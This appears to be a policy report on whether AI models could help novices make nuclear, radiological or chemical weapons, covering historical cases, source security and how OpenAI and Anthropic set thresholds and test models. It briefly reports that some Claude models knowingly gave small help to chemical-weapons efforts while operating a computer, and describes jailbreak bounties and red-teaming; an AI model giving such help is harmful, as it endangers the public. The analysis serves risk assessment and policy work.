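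Scholars disagree about whether a terrorist group that obtained fissile material could build a bomb. Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier argued in *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction: How Difficult?* (2006) that a capable and well-organised group might be able to make a crude one if it had enough of the right material. Its bomb would not have to be safe, reliable or small enough for a missile, as states want theirs to be. Case Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, also think a non-state group could possibly make a crude weapon with information that is already public, though they consider a modern one probably beyond such a group.

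Bunn also published a mathematical model in 2006, in which an illustrative set of inputs gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. No attack has happened in the two decades since. This is only weak evidence against the figure, because a 29% risk per decade would still leave about an even chance of no attack in twenty years.

John Mueller, a political scientist, thinks the danger is tiny. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he breaks a plot down into about twenty steps, including finding a corrupt insider, moving the material undetected, assembling a trustworthy team and getting the finished weapon to its target. If the group has a 50% chance at each step, its chance of completing all twenty is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Michael Levi's *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007) also stresses how many things can go wrong, but Levi takes the threat more seriously than Mueller. He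 complains that analysts tend to imagine a plot in which nothing fails, and concludes that several imperfect defences can work well together because a group has to get past all of them.

Mueller's calculation treats the steps as independent, but a group competent enough to steal plutonium is probably better than average at the other steps too. It also allows only one try at each step, but a group might approach a second seller if the first turned out to be a fraud. Many failures would alert the police, though, which would prevent a second try.

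The two sides are partly estimating different things. Bunn and Wier are mainly concerned with whether a group that already has the material would succeed, while Mueller's figure includes the chance of getting it. A group could have a one-in-three chance of building a crude bomb from stolen uranium but a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out the whole plot. Their real disagreement is about how likely a capable group is to get the material, and the trafficking records are too incomplete to settle it.

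Neither side is talking about a lone beginner. When asked about nuclear terrorism decades after the experiment, Selden thought it was possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had plenty of resources.

### What AI could change

AI does very little to help a lone novice get a nuclear weapon. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model raises someone's chance of mastering the necessary knowledge from 1% to 90%, but that person has only a one-in-a-million chance of getting the material. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the chance of success is still below one in a million. If the weapon would kill 100,000 people, the model's help adds less than a tenth of a death on average for each novice who tries. This result depends heavily on the chance of getting the material, which learning physics would not improve. OpenAI relied on much the same argument when it took nuclear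 weapons out of its tier.

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a year of interviews, a workshop and a survey of experts. It sums up AI's effect on nuclear weapons as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility". The experts expected AI to be most helpful to people who already had skills and resources. Several doubted that anyone who needed a chatbot to answer basic technical questions could act on the answers.

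The survey had between 20 and 42 respondents for most nuclear questions, largely from the United States and its allies, and the study did not test any models. Some of its reasons may also date quickly, such as Bajema and Zarka's point that public models make things up and beginners cannot spot the errors, which will matter less as models improve. Their argument about fissile material does not depend on models making errors, because a model that made none still could not produce plutonium.

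States could gain more from AI than a novice could, because a government that wants its first bomb can build the industry to produce fissile material. An AI system might do the work of engineers the government lacks or help it run a plant. Bajema and Zarka expect newcomers to benefit more than established nuclear powers, which have already refined their designs. Allison and Herzog are more worried, and argue that AI, combined with modern manufacturing, could help a government make at home what it would otherwise have to import under licence, and so hide its programme for longer.

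Allison and Herzog illustrate this with a simulation that scores the ability to hide a weapons programme and the ability to detect one. Hiding starts at 20 and detection at 50. The hiding score rises at a rate that depends on AI progress, and the detection score rises in occasional steps. As hiding pulls ahead, secret programmes become harder to catch, and a large lead tempts more governments to start one. In the simulation, the chance of at least one undetected weapons programme within ten years is 16% if AI progress soon levels off, 30% if it continues steadily and 76% if capabilities double every seven months.

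Allison and Herzog offer these numbers as an aid to thinking, not as predictions, and chose most of the inputs because they seemed plausible. They represent the limit that material places on AI by capping the hiding score at 120. But the detection score never rises above 82, even in the scenarios with heavy investment, so a hiding score that grows fast enough is bound to overtake it. With a cap of 60, the hiding score could never have got far ahead. The simulation is useful for comparing policies under stated assumptions, but it provides no evidence that AI is already helping states to hide weapons programmes.

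AI might help a well-funded group steal fissile material. Case Lackner and Kara's experts were most concerned that a model could combine large amounts of public information about nuclear sites and find weaknesses that a human reader would miss. A model might also help with hacking, deceiving staff, or posing as a legitimate supplier. AI could therefore affect the material term of the product model, which most discussions treat as fixed. Some of the experts replied that software could already search large document collections, and were unsure how much the newest models added. At the best-protected sites, someone would probably still have to get in physically.

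Even substantial help might leave the overall chance of success low. If AI raised the chance from 50% to 75% at five of Mueller's twenty steps, the overall chance would rise from about one to about seven in a million. The same help would matter more if Bunn is right that the starting chance is much higher.

The published assessments mostly agree that fissile material remains the main barrier, but they are less independent than they look. Case Lackner and Kara drew on two online meetings and on consultations, which the Frontier Model Forum paid for. The Forum's own paper came out of the same collaboration, and the Forum calls its findings preliminary. Most of the other researchers work at the same Vienna centre as Case Lackner or at the American institute that helped to found it. None of the assessments measured how much a model could help a real person, and much of the information needed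 for such a test is classified.

Those meetings also took place in July and October 2025, before Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in software (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026, *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*). The judgement that AI would do little to weaken security at nuclear sites therefore needs checking against newer models. Operators commonly cut their most critical control systems off from outside networks, which limits what a hacker can do, but the staff and supplier records that an intruder would also want may be easier to reach.

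The Frontier Model Forum suggests that testing and strengthening security at nuclear sites may be a better focus than the abilities of AI models. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so this conclusion suits its members, but Case Lackner, a former nuclear security officer at the IAEA, and Kara also expect the nuclear security community to do most of the work. The Forum points out that the relevant abilities are not specific to nuclear weapons and could also be used to attack other infrastructure. A developer would be more likely to find them by testing a model's hacking skills than by asking it about nuclear physics.

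## Why do radiological weapons fit poorly for a different reason?

A radiological weapon needs no fissile material. Its maker could use a radioactive source, which is a small amount of radioactive material sealed in a capsule, usually for use in a machine. Hospitals use these sources to treat cancer, and companies to sterilise medical equipment, inspect welds and search for oil. A novice could get this material more easily than fissile material and would need little expertise to cause contamination, but the weapon would probably kill few people.

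### How closely are sources held?

The United States has about 80,000 high-activity sources, according to the National Academies' *Radioactive Sources* (2021). A thief would have fewer places to try, because a single sterilisation plant can hold hundreds of sources. Nobody has a current count of the moderately dangerous sources.

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by how badly they could injure someone who handled them or stood nearby. For the two most dangerous categories, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires civilian users to run background checks on staff who have unescorted access and to monitor continuously for intruders. The rules for the third category are looser, although several hours of contact with one of those sources could cause permanent injury.

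The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has criticised this gap for years. In covert tests, its investigators have managed to buy radioactive material under false pretences. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) describes what happened when the NRC drafted a rule to tighten the checks on buyers. The commissioners split two against two, so the rule went no further, and NRC staff said that June that they had no plans to return to it. (A dirty bomb is a radiological weapon that uses explosives to spread the material.)

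The Department of Homeland Security thinks the most likely attacker is an insider, someone who already works with radioactive material. In April 2019 an employee of an Arizona company stole three sources, intending to release the material in public. NRC officials told GAO that such incidents are rare. Outsiders have also acquired material. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) cites two American far-right extremists, James Cummings and Brandon Russell, who had radioactive material. Neither used it in an attack, and both cases predate the chatbots that a novice-uplift tier is meant to cover.

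### Goiânia and Moscow

The best-documented case of a radioactive source contaminating a city was an accident. In 1987 two people in Goiânia, Brazil, removed a source from a radiotherapy machine that a clinic had left behind when it moved. They didn't know what it was and hoped it had scrap value. They broke it open while trying to take it apart, then sold the remains to a junkyard owner, who noticed that the caesium inside glowed blue. Friends and relatives came to look at it, and several families took fragments home.

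The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988) records that four people died and 20 needed hospital treatment. The IAEA also counted 28 people with radiation burns. The authorities screened about 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated, roughly one in 450. They found significant contamination in 85 houses, moved 200 people out of 41 of them, and demolished seven. The clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, and the National Academies put the cost of the clean-up at tens of millions of dollars.

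The people who spread the contamination in Goiânia had no relevant training and did not mean to spread anything, so contaminating part of a city clearly doesn't require expertise. The accident is a less certain guide to how many people an attack would kill. An attacker would try to expose more people than the scrap dealers did, but the worst-affected people in Goiânia had rubbed the glowing powder on their skin or eaten with contaminated hands, which people who knew about the danger would not do.

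In November 1995 Chechen separatists, then at war with Russia, told a Russian television crew where to find a package of caesium they had left in a Moscow park. They had not dispersed it, and nobody is known to have been hurt. The separatists wanted to show that they could get radioactive material into the capital, and the television coverage showed it. They needed a radioactive source and publicity, but did not need the technical skill to build a device.

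The National Academies reported that, as of 2021, nobody had used a device to disperse radioactive material in an attack. Estimates of such a device's effects therefore come from accidents and computer models.

### What contamination could cost

The most widely cited estimates come from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, which modelled two dirty bombs in New York City. GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019) summarises the results.

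| Sandia's estimates for New York City | Larger source | Smaller source |
|---|---|---|
| Early deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths from the evacuation | about 1,500 | about 800 |
| Economic damage | about $30 billion | about $24 billion |

A considerably smaller source reduces the damage by only a fifth, because much of the cost comes from evacuating, cleaning and closing an area. However, the second study was less thorough and scaled some of its results from the first, so it does not independently confirm them. Sandia also gave no range of uncertainty. It based its estimate of evacuation deaths on the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, where the evacuation killed many more people than radiation did, but an evacuation in New York might go better or worse.

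A 2019 accident in Seattle shows how much a far smaller release can cost. A contractor breached a caesium source while removing it from a research building at the University of Washington, and thirteen workers and observers received low doses of radiation. The university closed the whole building until April 2021 and relocated more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff. The US government estimated the total cost at $156 million, according to GAO. That figure reflects more than the clean-up, since the accident also disrupted over 80 research programmes.

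These costs depend partly on what the public and the authorities will accept. In Goiânia, political and public pressure led officials to set much stricter limits than a cost-benefit analysis would have supported, and the IAEA attributes the large volume of waste directly to those limits. A government could lower the cost of an attack by accepting slightly more residual radiation, but residents might refuse to move back.

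American agencies disagree about whether such costs should count. When the NRC decides how well users must protect a source, it considers early deaths and serious injuries from radiation but not economic damage. GAO brought together 18 experts, who generally agreed that this misses the main consequences. One said the NRC would have trouble justifying its existing strict rules if it applied its criteria consistently, because even a large source in a dirty bomb would be unlikely to cause early deaths.

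According to Euronews (2019), the NRC replied that GAO had relied on unlikely scenarios and selected expert opinions. The NRC also cited a 2018 government task force, which found no significant gaps that agencies were not already addressing. That finding is weaker support than it seems, because the NRC chairs the task force, and the task force itself recommended considering economic consequences in 2010.

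The disagreement affects even fairly cheap measures. In 2017 NRC staff judged that the risk did not justify adding moderately dangerous radioactive sources to the national tracking system, which would have cost about $11 million to set up and $1.7 million a year to run. If an attack would do $24 billion of damage, the running costs would be worth paying if tracking lowered the yearly chance of an attack by one in 14,000. Someone who rejects the measure has to think that an attack is very unlikely, that tracking would do little to prevent it, or that economic damage is not the NRC's concern.

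### Would an attack count as severe harm?

Unlike the NRC, OpenAI counts economic damage. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A radiological attack would probably cause too few deaths to qualify. Four people died in Goiânia, and Sandia expected no early deaths from radiation in either scenario. The 1,500 evacuation deaths come much closer to the threshold, and a somewhat worse event could reach it if such deaths count. But the number of these deaths depends heavily on how officials respond, since they could save some of the frail people most at risk by evacuating fewer of them or moving them more carefully.

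Economic damage is a better argument for including radiological weapons, but Sandia's estimates still fall short of $200 billion. One of GAO's experts thought the estimates might be too low, because New York has solid emergency plans and modern buildings that are easier to clean, and because local people usually demand a cleaner result than federal guidance requires. Those are good reasons to expect higher costs elsewhere, but the larger estimate would have to be nearly seven times higher to reach $200 billion. Several attacks at once might cause that much damage, as might one that kept people and businesses away from a major city for years.

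Unlike the case for pandemics, the case for calling radiological harm severe depends on the upper end of an uncertain range. OpenAI chose to study nuclear risks first because it expects them to be more severe than radiological ones.

### What a model would add

In the product model, advice can multiply the chance of success by at most 1/K₀, where K₀ is the novice's chance of passing the knowledge step without AI. If K₀ is 10%, as it might be for difficult laboratory work, advice could improve the chance of success up to tenfold. Perfect advice would raise it by only about a ninth if K₀ is 90%, which seems plausible for causing some local contamination.

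Suppose K₀ is 90% and the attacker has a 5% chance of getting a source and completing everything else. The overall chance is then 4.5%, and perfect advice would raise it to 5%. If better security halved the chance of getting a source, the overall chance would fall to 2.5% even with perfect advice. These figures are invented, but when knowledge is already close to sufficient, controls on sources will usually reduce the risk more than controls on models. Source controls also work against people who never use AI. An insider, whom Homeland Security considers the most likely attacker, already has access to the material and some professional knowledge of it, so a chatbot would add relatively little.

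The most direct control is to stop using radioactive sources where an alternative will work. X-ray machines can replace the caesium devices used to irradiate donated blood, and they contain no radioactive material to steal. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has removed 355 irradiators since 2004, according to HSToday's account of GAO's work, and Congress has set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators by the end of 2027.

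Replacing radioactive sources is slow and has drawbacks. Disposing of one caesium irradiator costs around $300,000, according to the National Academies, and hospitals in poorer countries may lack the reliable electricity needed to run alternatives to cancer-treatment sources. The Seattle accident happened during a removal under the American replacement programme. Even so, each successful removal permanently takes away a source that someone could have stolen, whereas a model's refusal stops one user on one occasion.

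### Could advice still make attacks more common or more damaging?

The argument so far concerns one attacker's chance of causing some contamination, which is only one factor in the expected harm:

expected harm ≈ number of attempts × P(success) × harm per success

If AI models doubled the number of attempts, they would double the expected harm, even if no attempt became more likely to succeed. Attempts could increase if chatbots made plots seem manageable to people who would otherwise have given up. Lone offenders might be the most affected, since they have no colleagues to consult.

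Advice could also increase the harm per success. In the Goiânia accident, people with no training contaminated several sites in a city, but that doesn't show they could do $30 billion of damage. Sandia's models drew on realistic knowledge of how such devices work, which a novice may not have. K₀ could therefore be high for a small incident and much lower for the attacks that come closest to OpenAI's bar. If so, a lack of knowledge does limit the worst attacks, and Goiânia isn't a good reason to dismiss AI uplift.

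The evidence for either effect is indirect. The National Academies list AI among several technologies that could help both attackers and defenders, but offer no test or case of a model helping with a radiological plot. Nuclear security officials told GAO in 2021 that interest in dirty bombs was increasing. By 2024 the agencies described the threat as credible and enduring, with occasional rises and falls, and GAO did not link these changes to AI. The Arizona theft and the two extremist cases show that some people want radioactive material and can get it, but they are not evidence of what a chatbot would add.

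A useful test would measure whether novices with a model plan much more damaging attacks than novices without one, rather than just whether they can describe how to cause contamination. Developers would have to keep the details secret. In the meantime, they can have their models refuse to help with radiological weapons without putting these weapons in the novice tier. OpenAI no longer has a radiological threshold that could hold up a release, but it still builds its models to refuse high-risk questions about making weapons and checks how well the refusals work. These refusals could deter some casual attempts with little inconvenience to legitimate users, since a hospital physicist rarely needs advice on building a weapon.

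## If chemical know-how is already widely available, what would a chemical threshold measure?

Terrorists and insurgents have used chemical weapons more often, and with more success, than any other weapon in the tier. The cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked two Japanese cities with nerve agent in the 1990s. Insurgents in Iraq added chlorine to a series of bombs in 2006 and 2007, and Islamic State later used mustard agent in both Iraq and Syria. Yet AI developers test their models mostly on biology and rank chemical attacks as less severe than biological ones.

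Much of the relevant chemistry is old and public, and that could count for or against a chemical threshold. A model has little to add if a novice can already find the information. But if a model can supply only information, good advice could help a novice a great deal with a weapon whose materials are fairly easy to get.

### What Aum Shinrikyo managed

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman et al., 2012), the standard study of the cult's weapons programmes, draws on interviews with former senior members. The cult had advantages that no novice has. US Senate investigators reported in 1995 that its assets exceeded a billion dollars. Published estimates of its spending on chemical weapons run to tens of millions of dollars. Its chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree in organic chemistry.

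Aum also tried and failed to make biological weapons. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), an account of the study's launch, reports Danzig's explanation that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a chemist with the right training can follow a recipe. The cult's leading biologist was a virologist with little experience of bacteria. Its chemists were working in their own field and could buy the equipment and materials they needed on the open market.

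In June 1994 members of the cult released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. On 20 March 1995 they released it on the Tokyo subway. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, counts 13 deaths and more than 5,500 injuries in Tokyo, while Tucker (2000), in *Toxic Terror*, puts the injured at more than a thousand. The higher figure probably includes the thousands of people who went to hospital with mild symptoms or none.

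The cult had wanted far more than this. It built a plant to produce sarin by the tonne and bought a Russian helicopter. The plant never worked at that scale, and its leaks made workers ill and led neighbours to complain about the smell. One early attack failed and contaminated the people carrying it out, according to Zanders. After a newspaper reported on New Year's Day 1995 that police had found traces of sarin's breakdown products near the cult's compound, the cult got rid of most of its stock. When its leaders learned in March that a police raid was coming, they had a new batch made in a hurry. It was impure, and the attackers had only a crude way of releasing it. Tucker thinks an ordinary bombing would probably have killed more people.

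Danzig's team also blames the way the group was run. Senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. The team calls the police pursuit "remarkably lax", but even occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times.

Aum Shinrikyo, a rich cult with trained chemists, made a nerve agent before most people had internet access, but it could not make much of it, handle it safely or deliver it well. These failures were partly due to a lack of knowledge. Running a chemical plant takes engineering experience that a laboratory chemist may lack, and a patient adviser might have caught some of the cult's mistakes, though it would have helped less with the police or the flattery within the group. Aum is a single, unusual case, so it is better evidence of which steps are hard than of how often other groups would get past them.

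### What the treaty controls

The best-known chemical agents are between about 70 and 110 years old, and the scientific literature on them is large. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but does not make this knowledge secret. The ban covers the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, including chemicals that appear on none of the convention's lists. Those lists, called schedules, determine how closely governments must monitor the production and trade of particular substances, with the tightest rules for chemicals that have hardly any peaceful use.

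The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, verifies that governments destroy their declared stockpiles and regularly inspects military and industrial sites, according to its *Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026). The last declared stockpile had been destroyed by July 2023, so there is now much less for a terrorist to steal. But the inspectors visit sites that governments have declared, and a small group working in a rented building is a matter for the national police, so the treaty requires each member state to make chemical weapons a crime. Aum carried out both of its attacks before the treaty took effect.

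Governments also license exports of sensitive chemicals and equipment, and sellers are supposed to report suspicious orders. These controls make a novice's work harder, but they can't make the materials as scarce as plutonium, because industry needs many of the same chemicals in large amounts. Water utilities worldwide, for instance, use chlorine to treat drinking water.

Beyond information and materials, scale is probably the biggest obstacle, because making or obtaining a larger amount raises the chance of accidents and of being noticed. The chemical attack on Halabja in 1988 killed thousands of people in a single day, but it was carried out by the Iraqi air force, supplied by a state weapons industry, and no non-state group has killed nearly as many people with chemical weapons.

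### Does wide availability make a model more or less useful?

One reason to expect little chemical uplift, as with radiological contamination, is that even perfect advice from a model adds little if a novice can already learn enough without it. Brent and McKelvey's example of the Norwegian ultranationalist supports this, since he taught himself difficult chemistry years before chatbots existed. OpenAI's criteria raise a similar doubt, because they require a risk in its Tracked Categories to be "net new", meaning that the same outcome was out of reach at that scale, by that kind of attacker or for that cost with the tools of 2021. A wealthy sect has already made sarin, so another doing so would not be net new, but a lone science graduate doing so would be.

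However, Danzig's remark about following a recipe applied to people who were "appropriately trained", not to novices. Anthropic argues that a model can sort good sources from bad and help when a procedure goes wrong. That also applies to chemistry, even if every fact the model offers is already online. A model might also protect an attacker from accidents, which have probably stopped some chemical plots.

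Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of getting all the chemistry right from 20% to 40%, and that the novice has a 25% chance of managing everything else. The model then adds five percentage points to the chance of success. In the earlier biological example, advice raised the equivalent chance from 10% to 20%, but the novice had only a 5% chance of managing everything else, so the gain was half a point. A model could therefore make a bigger difference to a novice's chances in chemistry than in biology because the materials are easier to get.

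The comparison changes when we count deaths. If the chemical attack would kill 13 people, as in Tokyo, those five points add about two-thirds of a death per attempt on average. If the biological attack would kill 10,000, half a point adds 50 deaths. A developer should worry about chemistry if it cares mainly about the number of attacks, and about biology if it cares mainly about the worst outcomes.

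The published thresholds do not make clear which of these a chemical test should track. OpenAI describes the risk at its High level as an increase in the "likelihood and frequency" of attacks with known biological or chemical agents, so a model could cross the threshold by helping novices repeat something like the Tokyo attack. But most of the injuries in Tokyo were not grave, and a similar attack would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Anthropic avoids some of this difficulty by limiting its threshold to weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its chemical threshold therefore depends mostly on scale, and a model that helped someone make a small amount of a known agent might not reach it.

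It is also unclear how often novices fail at the chemistry. We know about Aum and the Norwegian case because the people involved at least partly succeeded. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' would help measure the failure rate by having volunteers carry out harmless reactions of comparable difficulty. If most of the internet group finished, a model could add little. If most of them failed and most of the group with a model finished, the second view would look right.

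### Why Anthropic ranks chemical weapons below biological ones

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that chemical weapons have caused extremely damaging attacks, but judged them less likely than biological weapons to lead to a catastrophe of comparable size attributable to AI. An attacker would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic total, and each would give the authorities a chance to detect the campaign before then. Anthropic formed its views on both kinds of weapon with help from Deloitte, SecureBio and a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, and said it would keep examining chemical threats.

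A group whose attacks killed 13 people each would need more than 150 attacks to kill 2,000. If each attack had even a 10% chance of leading police to the attackers, the group would have about a 12% chance of carrying out 20 attacks without being found, and less than a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out 150.

Aum's history is less comforting, because police failed to stop the cult in the nine months between its attacks in Matsumoto and Tokyo. They at first suspected a local man whose wife had been badly poisoned in the Matsumoto attack. By the end of 1994 they had found chemical evidence near the cult's compound, but they still had not raided it when the cult struck again. The cult seems to have attacked sooner because it expected a raid. An early attack helps investigators only if they understand what they are looking at. Police would probably do better today, now that a nerve-agent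 attack is no longer unimaginable, but a group could also carry out several attacks on the same day, which would leave almost no time to react.

A single attack might also do much more harm than the one in Tokyo. Aum's sarin was impure and poorly delivered, mistakes that a better-advised group might avoid. Anthropic's argument therefore depends partly on models not helping much with scale and delivery, which a chemical evaluation could check.

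Anthropic's choice of safeguards reflects its ranking. It expects a novice making a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's protections) that work reliably on any question in the field. It pays up to $45,000 for a new jailbreak of this kind, and the hackers in the scheme test their methods on eight questions, all biological. A chemical project might take less time and need fewer answers, in which case a short-lived or unreliable jailbreak, which Anthropic considers less worrying, could be enough.

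### Biology tests as a stand-in for chemistry

According to a footnote in its 2025 framework, OpenAI builds safeguards against both biological and chemical threats. It prioritizes biological evaluations because biological threats are potentially more severe, and it uses them as indicators for the whole category. In practice, a model counts as High in both biology and chemistry if it reaches that level in biology, and in neither if it doesn't.

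Using a biological threshold as a stand-in for a chemical one is reasonable if models' abilities in the two fields rise together. To some extent they should, because reading papers critically, planning a procedure and working out why it failed are useful in both. The stand-in can be inexact as long as it gives warning early enough. For that, models must become dangerous in biology before they become dangerous in chemistry, or at about the same time.

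Biological tests may not always show whether a model can help a chemical novice. Danzig's comparison implies that written advice helps more in chemistry, which depends less on a feel for living things. If so, a model might be able to help a chemical novice while still failing at virology. Many of the biological tests also measure skills with no chemical equivalent, such as designing pieces of DNA or interpreting images from a virology laboratory.

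Training and tools can also make a model's abilities in chemistry and biology diverge. A company might build a model specially for chemists, or connect a general model to software that plans chemical reactions. It might also remove dangerous biology from the training data but leave the chemistry in, which would lower the model's biological scores without reducing its ability in chemistry. Abilities are uneven even within chemistry. Mirza and colleagues reported in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025 that the best language models beat the best human chemists in their study on average, but did much worse in some branches of chemistry than in others and failed some basic tasks.

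The stand-in now makes little difference for the most capable models, because they get chemical safeguards whether or not anyone has tested their chemistry. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in both biology and chemistry since it released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, and Anthropic applies its stricter protections to any model about as capable as Claude Opus 4. If the precaution is unnecessary, legitimate chemists will have some questions blocked needlessly, but developers can limit this by blocking only requests with no plausible peaceful purpose.

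A mistake could matter for smaller and cheaper models. In February, Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 under its lighter protections because it judged they had limited potential to help an attacker. It summarised the evidence in a table of "chemical and biological weapons capabilities", but every test listed is about biology. The conclusion may well be right, since both models are weaker in general, but a model can be poor at virology and competent at chemistry, and these tests would not reveal that.

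A developer could check fairly cheaply whether biological tests can stand in for chemical ones by giving a range of older and newer models matched tests in both fields. If the biological scores always crossed the danger level first, OpenAI's footnote would have good support. If the chemical scores crossed first even occasionally, the developer would need a separate chemical test for models near that level.

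### How much chemical testing is there?

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found only one human uplift trial across seven AI companies, Anthropic's trial on bioweapon planning.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a red-teaming exercise, in which specialists question a model to find out how much it could help an attacker. The chemical part involved two people with long experience in defending against chemical weapons.

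| Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Experts who questioned the model | over a dozen | 2 |
| Trials with human participants | 2 | none reported |
| Kinds of automated test | 4 | none reported |
| Harm in the experts' scenarios | far worse than COVID-19 | over 3,000 casualties |

The last row shows that Anthropic holds the two fields to different standards. Anthropic describes the chemical scenarios as exceeding the worst known terrorist attacks, so "casualties" presumably means deaths. On that reading, the figure is more than 200 times the death toll in Tokyo. A model could help a great deal with an attack on Tokyo's scale without scoring highly in an exercise about killing thousands. The test fits Anthropic's threshold, but it provides little information about smaller attacks, the only kind non-state groups have managed.

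Anthropic says the two experts' findings mirrored those of the biologists, who mostly thought the model saved specialists meaningful time but made serious errors of judgement. This modestly supports using biology as a stand-in for chemistry, but two experts are very few, and Anthropic does not publish separate chemical scores. Anthropic would see a sign that a model might help develop *novel* weapons if at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model the highest rating for helpfulness. If it applied that rule to chemistry alone, two experts could never meet it.

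The imbalance continued in September. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a heading for biological and chemical tests run by people, but its heading for automated tests mentions only biology. The card also includes an organic chemistry benchmark as one measure of how useful the model is to scientists. Anthropic could test the model more closely if scores on that benchmark jumped suddenly, though a general benchmark would not show whether the model helps with the steps at which attackers fail.

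Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop chemical weapons "in small ways" when they were operating a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). This result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model can be willing to help and still have nothing useful to offer. It does show that the models' refusals were unreliable in that setting, which is a good reason to fix them.

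Some testers outside the companies give chemistry more attention, though usually by asking models questions. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported in its first published results, in May 2024, that several models answered more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhDs. WMDP, a public set of questions about hazardous knowledge from the same year, has 408 on chemistry and 1,273 on biology. Tests like these take little effort to repeat, but they are a poor guide to uplift where facts are already easy to find, because a model can score well without giving a novice anything new.

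### What the treaty body worries about

OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group report published in March, concluded that AI tools could reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify a toxic chemical, and that some future threats might not appear in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The group did not test any models.

One of its examples is a 2022 study in which researchers reversed the aim of a drug-discovery program so that it proposed tens of thousands of molecules it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known agents. The study showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but the researchers did not make any of the molecules, and a novice could not learn from a list of predictions how to produce or use one.

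The group was more concerned about combining AI tools with automated laboratories. Some companies run "cloud laboratories", where customers design an experiment online and machines carry it out. If such services spread, a person could in principle have a chemical made without handling the ingredients or owning any equipment. OPCW inspectors and national authorities who monitor chemical purchases would then see only some of the relevant activity. In the product model, this combination would affect the equipment step as well as the knowledge step, weakening the argument that practical difficulties protect us even when the information is widely available.

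This is still mostly a concern about the future. The group notes that automated laboratories are mainly in advanced research centres, and cites a review that considered the security risks manageable with proper oversight. It suggests that providers check who their customers are, screen requests for prohibited or especially dangerous chemicals, and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. The testing proposal is based on an analysis written about biology, and the group says only that similar methods "may be relevant" to chemistry.

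Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, connected to the right equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. The framework has no equivalent test for chemical threats. A model that could make a nerve agent this way would count as Critical only if it could also enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. Making sarin would not meet that second test, because sarin has been known since 1938.

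## What did OpenAI change in April 2025, and does its reasoning hold?

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework. It kept the novice threshold for biological and chemical weapons, and moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a new list of risks that it studies without setting thresholds. In a February update for the AI summit in Paris, OpenAI (2025) had said that a revision with refined thresholds was coming.

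### One grade for four weapons

Under the beta version of December 2023, OpenAI gave each model a single grade for CBRN threats. A low grade meant the model was about as useful to an attacker as a textbook or search engine. A critical grade could mean that the model would enable anyone, trained or not, to make a known weapon. OpenAI graded models both before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the grade after safeguards was medium or lower. If that grade was still critical, OpenAI could work on the model only to make it safer.

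Help with any one of the four types of weapon could raise a model's grade, so in principle OpenAI would have had to hold back a model that was dangerous only in nuclear physics. In practice, biology was more likely to decide the grade, because OpenAI already thought the materials for biological and chemical weapons were easier to get.

OpenAI had separated CBRN from cybersecurity and its other categories partly because abilities in different fields may improve at different rates, and it wanted to respond as soon as any one ability became dangerous. The same argument would support giving each type of weapon its own threshold. In 2025 OpenAI split the CBRN group, but it set thresholds only for biological and chemical weapons.

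The new version also changed what the remaining thresholds cover. In 2023, OpenAI would have graded a model Critical if it enabled untrained people to make a known biological weapon, and would have had to stop developing it until safeguards lowered the grade. Under the 2025 wording, the same model is High, so OpenAI can continue developing it and can release it once the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also dropped a clause that gave a High grade to any model that helped an expert create a new weapon, even a weak one.

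### What a Research Category leaves out

Biological and chemical weapons now form a Tracked Category. Nuclear and radiological weapons form a Research Category, which carries far fewer obligations.

| OpenAI's 2025 rules | Tracked Category | Research Category |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | High and Critical | None |
| Testing | At each covered deployment | No fixed schedule |
| Release | At High, only with sufficient safeguards | No set condition |
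| Security of the model's weights | Stricter controls at High | No controls tied to the category |
| Publication | Test results for major releases | Summaries of findings "where feasible" |

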